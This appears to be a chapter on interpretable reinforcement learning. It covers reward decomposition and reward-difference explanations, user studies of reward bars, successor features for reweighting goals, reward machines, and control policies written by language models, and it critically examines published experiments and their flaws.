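A designer can adapt an agent to a new goal by changing one weight, but only if the numbers being weighted keep their meaning. In a PW-Net they may not, because training fits the similarity scores to the old behaviour. An agent with a decomposed reward predicts each kind of reward separately, so a person can see which kinds favour an action and change how much each kind counts.

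### One policy behind every forecast

When the delivery robot took its detour, its values for fetching, collision and energy added up to the total Q-value because they all assumed the same policy $\pi$ afterwards. Written out in full:

$$\sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right] = Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The equation holds for good and bad policies alike, but it generally fails if each component assumes a policy of its own.

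Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave up the shared policy in order to learn faster. Their system, HRA, trains each component as if it were the only reward. After a step to state $s'$, it moves the estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ towards

$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

and it chooses actions by the sum of the components. Van Seijen and colleagues state openly that acting on this sum is generally not optimal.

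*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives a clear example of what can go wrong. In its grid task, Cliffworld, reaching a treasure earns 15 points and ends the episode, and a gold bar elsewhere earns 10. When the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure, it kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the gold is worth 9 from this cell because of its distance. The values would then be as follows.

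| Action | Treasure | Gold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the treasure | 15.00 | 0.00 | 15.00 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.85 | 8.91 | 23.76 |

The treasure component's value is calculated as if the agent will go up after the bump, while the gold component's value is calculated as if it will head for the gold. The agent can't do both. It is still in the same cell, so it computes the same values and hits the wall again.

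In general, the best policy for one component collects at least as much of that component as the shared optimal policy does. The separately optimal values therefore add up to at least the true optimum, and usually more. The excess would be harmless if it were equal for all actions, but in Cliffworld it was much larger for the useless move.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid the problem with decomposed Q-learning. It first finds the next action that is best overall, and then uses this action to update every component:

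$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})\right)$$

If the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, this rule provably finds both an optimal policy and the correct value of each component under that policy. There is no such proof for neural networks. In Cliffworld, however, a version with simple networks learned component values very close to the true ones, while HRA's stayed far off. RD², from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), chooses the next action jointly in the same way.

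HRA still played very well in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, scoring 23,770 points from random starting positions, compared with 15,375 for a human player and 2,251 for the best earlier method. It had a separate component for each of the game's more than 150 objects. Van Seijen and colleagues also gave a standard deep agent the objects' positions, and it scored only 589, so better input alone does not explain the result. But HRA also had stored values for reaching each place on the map and hand-set weights for pellets, fruit and ghosts.

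These map values describe an agent that moves at random. All components then share one policy, so their values add up exactly to the value of the total reward under that policy. Choosing the action with the highest sum worked well in mazes, but the values would be a strange explanation of that choice because each is a forecast of what a random walker would collect.

### Why one action beats another

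Suppose a row of shelves blocks the delivery robot's way, and it can go around on the left or the right.

| | Fetching | Collision | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Right | 5.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 |
| Left minus right | +3.0 | −2.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

The last row, without its total, is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation:

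$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Each positive entry is a reason for the chosen action and each negative entry is a reason against it. With three components a person can take in the whole row, but with ten or more it becomes tiring. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that settle the choice. It starts from the total disadvantage of the chosen action,

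$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

and finds the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than $d$. For the robot, $d$ is 2.5. The fetching advantage of 3 is enough to outweigh it, so energy drops out of the explanation.

The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make these advantages necessary. If $v$ is the sum of the selected advantages without the smallest one, the explanation lists the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size is greater than $v$. Here only one advantage is selected, so $v$ is 0 and the collision disadvantage exceeds it. The full explanation is that the robot goes left because the gain in fetching outweighs the greater risk of a collision.

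If the collision disadvantage were 3.5 instead of 2.5, the robot would still go left, by half a point, but the fetching advantage alone would no longer outweigh the disadvantage. The explanation would have to include energy too, because leaving it out gives a $v$ of 3, which is less than the collision disadvantage.

These comparisons can expose faults in an agent that performs well. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a rocket, Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward into crashing, landing, two kinds of fuel and four shaping rewards, which are extra points that guide learning. Two agents landed safely and reliably, but even close to the ground, the shaping rewards for low speed and nearness to the pad determined their actions, and the penalty for crashing had little influence. The HRA agent had a different fault, which would not have been visible in the total Q-value. It predicted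 positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, which had produced small positive errors early on and then amplified them.

### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested decomposed rewards on 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did. One group received no explanation, while the others saw saliency maps, bars for six types of reward, or both. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

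People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, gave significantly better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012). The corresponding effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This was a real flaw caused by the learning algorithm, a decomposed form of SARSA. SARSA learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units. The random moves stopped after training, but the predictions still included their effects. For this reason, Juozapaitis and colleagues reject decomposed SARSA as a basis for explanations.

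The reward bars helped less with prediction. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation and did not improve during the session. At one decision point, everyone who saw only the bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they underestimated how much the agent's own health mattered. At three others, participants who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw none did best. Seeing both also slowed participants by more than the two separate delays combined, which suggests that some had too much to read.

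Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined reward bars with policy summaries, which are small selections of states that show how an agent behaves. They selected states either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks states in which the choice of action matters a lot. Participants saw one kind of summary, with or without reward bars, which made four conditions. They had to work out the differing priorities of agents that drove on a highway or played Pacman, such as speed over lane changes. After screening, 127 people remained in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

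Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only without the bars. Adding it to the bars brought no significant benefit overall. It seemed to help where an agent's priorities were close together, but those results are very uncertain. In the highway study, people with the bars answered more accurately but were no more confident or satisfied than those without them.

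Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well. Participants had to say which reward an agent valued most, and the bars display the expected amount of each. The groups also differed in that people with bars saw still images and the others saw short videos.

A more serious problem is that Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, which makes the bars unreliable as forecasts. The speed bar shows how much speed reward the car would collect if it pursued only speed reward after the present move. The bars do show what the agent acts on, because they add up to the numbers that determine its action. They may therefore do little harm when the question is about the agent's priorities, but they could mislead someone who wants to know how the car will drive. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find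 reward decomposition appealing because it avoids some of the concerns about other explanation methods, but how far it does so depends on the learning rule used to produce the bars.

### Changing the weights without relearning

Neither study asked what the agent would do if its priorities changed, although correct bars hold much of the answer. Suppose the office decides that a collision is twice as bad as before. The robot can keep its three forecasts and double the weight of one:

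$$Q_w^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c w_c\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Left is now worth 8 − 6 − 1 = 1 and right is worth 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, so the robot goes right without any new training. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind its choice.

These new values are exact, but they describe the old policy. The 2 points for going right are the value of taking that one step and then behaving as the robot did when the collision penalty was half as large. If the robot instead picks the action with the highest reweighted value in every state, it follows a new policy. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that this policy does at least as well as the old one under the new weights.

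The new policy may still not be the best one. Suppose a third route behind the shelves avoids the cart and earns 3 points if the robot follows it to the end. The old policy would turn round after one step along this route and go left as usual. The stored values for that first step therefore reflect a wasted move followed by the risky route, so they are lower than the values for going left directly. The robot goes right for 2 points instead of taking the route worth 3.

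### Successor features and a library of policies

One remedy is to keep several policies. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to combine them when the reward changes and everything else stays the same. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w$$

For the robot, $\phi$ could contain three counts: parcels fetched, collisions and moves. The weights $w$ are then 10, −20 and −1. Because the weights don't change during an episode, they can move outside the expectation:

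$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi_{t+1}\,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]^{\top} w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

The vector $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ holds the successor features, the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect under $\pi$. For the left route they are 0.8 parcels, 0.15 collisions and 1 move. Multiplied by the weights, these give the familiar 8, −3 and −1. Successor features are thus a reward decomposition with the prices taken out. The agent can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning methods, since

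$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

Suppose the robot has also learned a more careful policy for an office where collisions count three times as much. It now has two forecasts for each route.

| Policy after the first move | Route | Fetching | Collision | Energy | Old total | Total with collisions doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Left | 8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
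| First | Right | 5.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Careful | Left | 7.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Careful | Right | 4.9 | −0.3 | −2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Generalised policy improvement takes the action with the best forecast under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The robot goes left after all, because going left and then driving carefully is worth 2.6. It repeats this comparison in every state, so it may use different policies for different parts of a journey.

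The guarantee is that the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, from any state. To see why, let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the best stored forecast for an action, and suppose that it comes from policy $\pi_i$. Then

$$Q_{\max}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right] \le r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\max}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

The inequality holds because the combined policy $\pi$ picks the action with the highest stored forecast in $s'$, which can't be lower than the forecast for the action $\pi_i$ would take. Repeating this step at $s'$ and every later state replaces the stored forecasts with rewards that $\pi$ earns, while discounting shrinks the remaining forecast term to zero. This gives $Q_{\max}(s,a) \le Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. If each stored forecast may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the lower bound on $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ drops by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

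Barreto and colleagues also bound the distance from the optimum. If the library contains optimal policies for earlier weights $w_j$, the loss on a task with weights $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of a feature vector. The bound gets smaller as the new weights approach familiar ones, which makes sense, but its size is less reassuring. Doubling the collision penalty moves the robot's weights by 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of at least 400 points, although all the values in the example are below 10.

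### How well the library transfers

In practice the method did much better than the bound suggests. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect objects in four connected rooms. The values of the three object classes changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reuses old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agents kept learning during each task, so this is evidence of faster adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer.

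The second experiment did include a zero-shot test. An agent controlling a simulated two-joint arm trained on four of 12 target positions, and as training progressed it also improved at reaching the other eight. However, the designers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the test goals were already represented. The result shows that the agent can act on a new weighting of known features, which is easier than handling a goal that the features leave out.

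Some agents in the four-room experiment learned their features from data instead of receiving them from the designers. These agents reached good performance sooner than the agent that was given the exact features. But learned features have no names, so a person could no longer read the forecasts in terms of parcels and collisions.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that successor features are specific to one policy. If a new reward changes the best action at a later state, the correct features change at earlier states too. In their experiment, the goal moved between the corners of a ten-by-ten grid, and the agent carried over one set of features. Its episodes took 34.5 steps on average, compared with 99.5 for an agent that carried over Q-values. However, the successor-feature agent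 had to return to almost random exploration after every change of goal to achieve this. With random moves held at 30%, it learned the first goal but ran out of time on the next ones.

A library of stored policies reduces this problem, because the agent can compare them before it learns anything new. But it does not help with a reward component that nobody recorded. If office staff want the robot to be quiet near meeting rooms, the agent has no noise forecast to reweight. The designer could add one and estimate it for each stored policy, but none was trained to be quiet, so even the best of them might be loud.

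New dynamics cause a different failure. If the cart starts to move two cells at a time, the left route might involve 0.4 expected collisions instead of 0.15. The penalty for each collision has not changed, so the robot has to relearn its forecasts rather than change its weights. Until it does, the reward bars are still readable but show the wrong values. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) adds memory to later relatives of successor features so that an agent can respond to dynamics it cannot observe directly. It trains agents on simulated walking bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tests them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. These agents are neural networks built for transfer, and their features are not named components that a person can read.

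### Goals that come in stages

Some goals depend on what has already happened. Suppose the robot must check in at a desk before it fetches parcel A and then parcel B. Its state does not record whether it has checked in, so the same move can deserve a reward at one time and none at another. A reward machine solves this by dividing the task into stages:

```
stage 1    at_desk    ->  stage 2     +1
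stage 2    has_A      ->  stage 3     +10
stage 3    has_B      ->  finished    +10
```

Each line gives the present stage, the event that ends it, the next stage and the reward. A labelling function decides which events are true, for example by testing whether the robot is at the desk. Formally, if $u$ is the stage and $L$ the labelling function, the machine moves to

$$u_{t+1} = \delta\big(u_t,\, L(s_{t+1},a_t)\big)$$

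after each step, where $\delta$ is the table of transitions. The policy receives both $s$ and $u$, so the process is Markov again.

A person can read the order of the stages and change it by editing a few lines. The machine makes the task readable and shows what the agent is currently trying to do, but it doesn't explain why the agent takes a particular action, because the policy that carries out each stage is usually still a neural network. Stages identified only by number are also difficult to reuse, since stage 2 of one machine is unrelated to stage 2 of another.

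### Reward machines written by a foundation model

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the work of writing the machines and the problem of reuse. A foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o) receives a description of the task and an image of the environment. It writes the machine, the labelling functions as Python code, and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". Another model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can intervene. A language model then turns each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that the policy receives instead of a stage number. Stages with similar instructions have similar embeddings, even when they belong to different machines.

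With the machines, the agent reached nearly perfect scores on three grid tasks that involve finding keys and opening doors in the right order, while none of the alternatives made progress. In a game like Minecraft, it also learned to mine a diamond, which requires collecting wood, stone and iron first. The standard agents received points only at the end, whereas the machine rewarded every stage, so these results are stronger evidence for the value of intermediate rewards than of readable ones.

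In a separate experiment, Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the embeddings by training a single agent on up to ten grid tasks at once. Its success rate stayed high only when it had both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. With the rewards alone, the agent had no information about which stage it was in.

There is less evidence for zero-shot transfer. The agent trained on tasks A and B, then received a machine for a new task C, which combined stages like those it had practised. It solved C without further training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues claim transfer only to new combinations within the same domain. They demonstrate it on a composite task and do not give a success rate over a large set of unseen tasks, so it is hard to know how often transfer would work.

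Reading the published machines and code also turns up faults. For a robot arm that has to move an object to a goal, part of the machine is:

```
stage 0    near_object      ->  stage 1    +0.20
stage 1    grasp_success    ->  stage 2    +0.40
stage 2    lost_grasp       ->  stage 0    -0.40
```

An arm that approaches the object, grasps it and lets go gains 0.20 points per round. Before discounting, eight rounds earn 1.60, more than the 1.50 for completing the task. Creus Castanyer and colleagues prove that their machines preserve the best policy if no such loop has a positive total. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but the arm's machine does not. Results were still good on most of the arm's tasks, though another agent could exploit the loop. A person can find the loop by adding three numbers, which would be impossible if the reward were a neural network.

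Another fault would directly affect transfer. In one of the key-and-door tasks, the function that tests whether the agent has entered the goal room only checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns. If the room were on the other side, the agent would receive the reward in the wrong place. The labelling functions also read the simulator's internal record of what the agent is carrying and which doors are open. A real robot would need a perception system to supply these facts.

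People had to correct the reward machines in three of the seven groups of tasks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues list. One machine did not cover the case where the agent drops a key, another gave too few intermediate rewards, and the robot-arm machines led the agent to hold an object without moving it. For 1,000 further tasks, a language model judged whether the machines were correct. Larger models wrote correct machines more often, but the judge was from the same model family as one of the models that did best.

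Transfer also relies on similar instructions requiring similar behaviour. That is reasonable for picking up a red key and picking up a blue one, but "pick up the key" and "put down the key" are also worded similarly and require different behaviour. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues plotted the embeddings of thousands of instructions, the start, middle and end stages formed separate clusters, so similarity partly reflects a stage's place in its task. A hospital robot given a clear reward machine could still fail at a stage called "call the lift" if its policy had never practised anything like it.

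## Structure written by language models instead of people

When the delivery robot moves to a hospital ward, its old program fails, and somebody has to supply new sensors, relations or example states before the robot can learn a new one. Language models can now write much of this structure, as they did for FunSearch's maze program and ARM-FM's reward machines. The old policy still fails on the ward, but this matters less if a model can write another readable policy for a few dollars. A person still has to check each new policy, and the model may do worse on a ward than in the well-known games researchers use to test it.

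### A controller revised after every game

In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, writes whole policies in Python. The model receives a general instruction, the possible actions and the format of an object list that gives positions, sizes and velocities, but not the rules of the game. Its program plays one episode, then the model reads a record of the play with the score and writes a revised program. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the highest-scoring program.

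In Pong, one early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stayed still when it was within 8 pixels. The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The revised program aims at where the ball will be five steps later. In simplified form, with heights measured from the top of the screen, it is:

```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if player.y < target - 4:      down
elif player.y > target + 4:    up
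else:                          stay
```

If the ball is at 100 and moves down 3 pixels per step, the old program steers the paddle towards 100 and the new one steers it towards 115. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode. The program doesn't use the position of the opponent's paddle, so it can't contain the shortcut that made other Pong agents fail when the opponent stopped moving. Ahmed and colleagues did not test it on altered versions of Pong.

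Finding this program took seven calls to the language model and about 25,000 game steps. The neural method PPO scored higher in Pong after 20 million steps. Across six Atari games, the written programs beat this version of PPO in three and lost in three. These are the best single-episode scores from each run, so they probably overstate how well the programs play on average. Revision is also unreliable, since the current program scored below the best one found so far in 72% of the episodes.

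### Eight altered versions of Flappy Bird

In Flappy Bird, the player makes a bird flap to steer it through gaps between pipes. Ahmed and colleagues took the best program from each of three runs on the original game and tested it on eight versions that changed gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed or gap width. This tested the programs on new dynamics, which the TORCS and Karel experiments did not do.

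All three programs, unchanged, survived to the 20,000-step limit in four of the versions: stronger gravity, drag that depends on speed, gravity that increases mid-game, and a narrower gap. The printed program calculates the gap's position from the pipes in view and flaps when the bird is too far below the middle, which may explain the result. Under stronger gravity, the bird drops to that point sooner, so the program flaps sooner.

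Where a program failed, Ahmed and colleagues kept its structure and used experience of the altered game to search for better numbers. Refitting restored full survival in three of five failing cases and improved the other two, but it did not restore successful play when gravity was reversed. If a flap pushes the bird down in the reversed game, the program has to flap when the bird is above the gap instead of below it, and changing the thresholds cannot reverse that rule. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that reversed gravity would need a structural change to the program, but they do not report asking the model for one. They also do not report how PPO performed on the eight versions, so the experiment shows that these programs transfer but does not show whether they transfer better than a neural network.

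### Separating the numbers from the structure

Language models are better at choosing a control rule than at choosing its constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters. The system replaces every number in a generated program with a placeholder. A simple search then tries values for the placeholders in simulation, and the best programs go back to the model as examples to improve on. Most programs had fewer than 20 numbers to fit.

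Using a search to fit the constants in the control rules raised the reward on all five tasks. The gain was small for swinging up a pendulum, from 533 to 591, but large for a simulated four-legged robot, from 62 to 181. The language model was fairly small, with seven billion parameters, and a stronger model might produce better constants. But without the search, the system could reject a sound control rule merely because its constants were wrong.

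For simulated bodies with several motors, Ahmed and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. The model writes a list of features $\phi$, such as forward speed or the difference between the front and back legs, and a search fits a matrix $W$ that turns them into motor commands:

$$a = \text{clip}\big(W\,\phi(s,t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time since the start, which lets the controller produce a regular gait, and clipping keeps the commands within the motors' limits. The controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, travelled 213 metres in 1,000 steps. On Humanoid, the controller received a reward of 473 while moving slightly backwards, because the task also rewards staying upright.

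These controllers are harder to read than the Pong program. Each of HalfCheetah's 14 features has a plain meaning, but the controller combines them using 84 fitted weights to control six motors. A reader can see that forward speed affects a knee, but would need to add up 14 terms to predict the knee's movement.

### Policies written from the environment's source code

A language model that can read the simulator's code can learn the rules without playing. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. Codex wrote a policy as a program, tested it in up to 1,600 episodes per task and revised it. The finished program received only the observations an ordinary agent gets.

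The 16 online tasks covered StarCraft battles, coordination between several agents, navigation on grids, and controlling a lander or a walking robot. The programs beat standard model-free methods, which do not learn a model of the environment, on every task except a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine. Model-based methods, which learn such a model, beat the programs on four tasks: the same battle, one coordination task and both walking tasks.

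The programs usually needed far less experience. On a task that required finding a key and opening a door, they reached an 80% success rate after about 1,800 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a model-based method. On the simpler walking task, the difference was small, with 530,000 steps for the programs and 633,000 for PPO. Using the language model cost between about $1 and $26 per task.

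Zhang and colleagues also tested policies built from fixed recordings, without new trials. They used D4RL, a standard collection of such recordings, where a score of 100 roughly corresponds to expert performance.

| Group of tasks | Best average of the other methods | GPT-6 Astra's policies |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| Walking a four-legged body through a maze | 63.0 | 71.7 |
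| Using kitchen objects with a robot arm | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| Running, hopping and walking | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Dexterous manipulation with a robot hand | 34.8 | 17.4 |

The policies did best on tasks where a person could also describe a plan, such as following a route and braking before a turn. They did poorly on locomotion and dexterous manipulation, where success depends on many small, precisely timed forces. In promising states, one policy for a two-legged walker matched the recorded actions more closely than a simpler baseline did, but it finished behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 test episodes.

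Reading the source code helped the language model less than the paper's title suggests. Zhang and colleagues repeated the online experiment with the same model, giving it a description of the task and feedback from trials, but no code. Scores were higher with the code on eight tasks, lower on three and equal on five. Even without the code, the programs beat the model-free methods on the same 15 tasks. Most of the online success therefore seems to come from the model's existing knowledge and its ability to learn from trials.

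The code made a larger difference when the agent could not run trials. On the kitchen task with mostly incomplete demonstrations, the agent scored 96 with the code and 41 without it. The recordings showed when the robot earned a reward but not which object it was for. The code contained the test for each object, so the agent could sort the recorded movements by what they achieved.

### One revision for a changed task

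Zhang and colleagues then took finished programs and changed the task. They first ran each program unmodified, then gave the model the program, the environment's code and a description of the change, and allowed it one revision. The model could not run the environment or the revised program, so the experiment shows how far a model can adapt a policy by reading alone.

| Changed task | Original program | After one revision |
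|---|---|---|
| Four grid tasks, smaller field of view | 0–1% | 99–100% |
| Four grid tasks, whole grid visible | 0–11% | 100% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles on a larger grid | 84% | 100% |
| The same task on smaller grids, random starting positions | 15–19% | 100% |
| StarCraft, 10 marines against 11 | Does not run | 94% |
| StarCraft, 5 marines against 6 | Does not run | 14% |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | Does not run | 0% |
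| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9, shorter sight | 4% | 2% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9, longer sight | 98% | 71% |

The programs transferred badly, often for trivial reasons. A smaller field of view changes the length of the input, so the program misreads each number, and showing it the whole grid did as much harm for the same reason. The model could correct such mistakes by reading the code. The StarCraft battles require new tactics as well as a new input format, and a single revision there often failed or made a good program worse. The model might have done better if it could have tested its revisions.

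With intermediate rewards removed and a reward only at the end, the language model's programs still won every battle on three StarCraft maps, while QMIX, the standard method, won none. In the battle of eight marines against nine, the programs' win rate fell from 85% to 56%. A language model can read what the reward is for, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to reach the reward by chance before it can learn from it. The model wrote new programs for this test instead of reusing old ones.

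### Written rules that choose among neural skills

Since fine motor control is the weak point of written programs, a designer might leave it to neural networks and have the language model write only the decisions above them. NEXUS, from Emunds and colleagues, is built in this way. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reads the game's manual and a description of the object list, then proposes a few skills, a reward for each skill and rules for choosing between them. Each skill is a separate neural network that learns from its own reward. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies, the final rules are:

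```
if oxygen_low or all_divers_collected:    surface
elif enemy_close:                         fight enemies
elif diver_available:                     rescue divers
else:                                     fight enemies
```

In another version of NEXUS, several rules can apply at once, and a trained network chooses among the skills they allow. Emunds and colleagues compare the size of both sets of rules with that of a policy from NUDGE, an earlier method that learns weighted logic rules.

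| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules limit a network's choice | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The comparison favours NEXUS because its rules specify less of the agent's behaviour. One of NUDGE's rules makes a right-facing submarine fire to the right if an enemy is visible on that side at the same depth. In NEXUS, the "fight enemies" network decides when to fire, and nobody can read how it makes that decision.

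The rules did help on simplified games. Emunds and colleagues trained agents on the original versions of Seaquest and Kangaroo, then tested them with all threats removed. In Kangaroo, a kangaroo climbs past monkeys to rescue its child. NEXUS builds on PQN, a standard neural method, while BlendRL combines logic rules with a neural policy. The table shows the number of divers rescued in Seaquest and the share of the level completed in Kangaroo, which can exceed 100%.

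| Agent | Seaquest, original | Seaquest, simplified | Kangaroo, original | Kangaroo, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, network chooses the skill | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, rules limit a network's choice | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

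The three versions of NEXUS use the same object list and the same skill rewards, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of readable rules than most transfer experiments. The effect was large in Seaquest. When no enemy is close, the rules stop selecting the fighting skill as long as there are divers to rescue, whereas the network that chose skills freely had learned its preferences in a sea full of enemies. In Kangaroo, however, the rules-only version completed less of the simplified level than the network-only version.

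BlendRL outperformed every version of NEXUS on both simplified games, and NUDGE did so on Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the detailed logic that people wrote for BlendRL and NUDGE. That is probably right, and it means that structure people wrote by hand still transferred better here than structure people built from GPT-4o's drafts. BlendRL's Seaquest results varied enormously between runs.

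### The corrections people made

Emunds and colleagues revised GPT-4o's drafts. For Seaquest, they reduced four skills to three, set the distance at which an enemy counts as close, reordered the rules, and rewrote the rewards. For Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they wrote all the skill rewards themselves.

The published drafts show why this was necessary. GPT-4o's function for counting rescued divers subtracts the number of divers on the screen from six. If no diver is in view, it returns six, and the draft rules would send the submarine to the surface even with no divers on board. The agent gets the draft reward for fighting whenever the number of enemies on the screen falls, which can also happen when an enemy swims out of view. Someone who knows the game can easily find both mistakes by reading the code line by line.

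*OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar mistakes when a language model wrote the reward for an entire Atari game. The system first prompts the model for relations between objects, such as whether the chicken in Freeway has collided with a car, then for a reward that uses these relations, and finally for a version scaled between −1 and 1. The Freeway reward gives 1 for reaching the top of the screen and a small amount for progress, and deducts 1 for a collision.

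Agents trained on these rewards never saw the true score, but in Freeway and Seaquest they did nearly as well as agents trained on it. They also learned in Pong, but stayed well below the usual level. When Kaufmann and colleagues skipped the request for relations, the Freeway reward failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent learned nothing. The request may have helped the model avoid this mistake, but the shorter procedure also skipped the scaling step, so the comparison does not show whether the request made the difference. The trained policies were ordinary neural networks that worked from images, so a person can read the goal but not the policy, as with reward machines.

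### What a hospital would still have to provide

In the Atari experiments, people had already worked out how to find the objects. Code to Control and OCALM use object lists from OCAtari, and NEXUS reads objects directly from a rebuilt version of each game. Emunds and colleagues added noise to the positions and made the detector miss 10% of objects, but only during testing. Every agent lost much of its Seaquest score, although the Kangaroo scores rose. Agents that had also trained with the noise did better in Seaquest.

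People also write the documents given to the model. NEXUS needs a game manual, and Zhang and colleagues supplied descriptions of each task, its observations and its actions. Hospital staff would have to write something similar about the lifts, the corridors and the patients the robot must not disturb. If they forgot to say that the robot must keep clear of emergency trolleys, the model might still produce that rule from its general knowledge of hospitals, but staff could not count on it.

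Above all, these methods need a setting where failures do no harm. Ahmed and colleagues' programs improved by losing games, and Zhang and colleagues allowed 1,600 trial episodes. No source code describes a real ward, so somebody would have to build a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the simulator and reality can make a policy unreliable. Building one may take far more work than writing a small language of sensors and actions, so these methods save human effort mainly where a good simulator already exists.

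### Whether generated programs stay readable

The Pong program takes a minute to read. The printed Flappy Bird program is still short, but it contains three tests of the bird's speed that have no effect, because the program does nothing whether they succeed or fail. A reader who skims the code would conclude that the bird's speed matters there. Comments can also mislead. One in the Pong program refers to ten steps where the code uses five.

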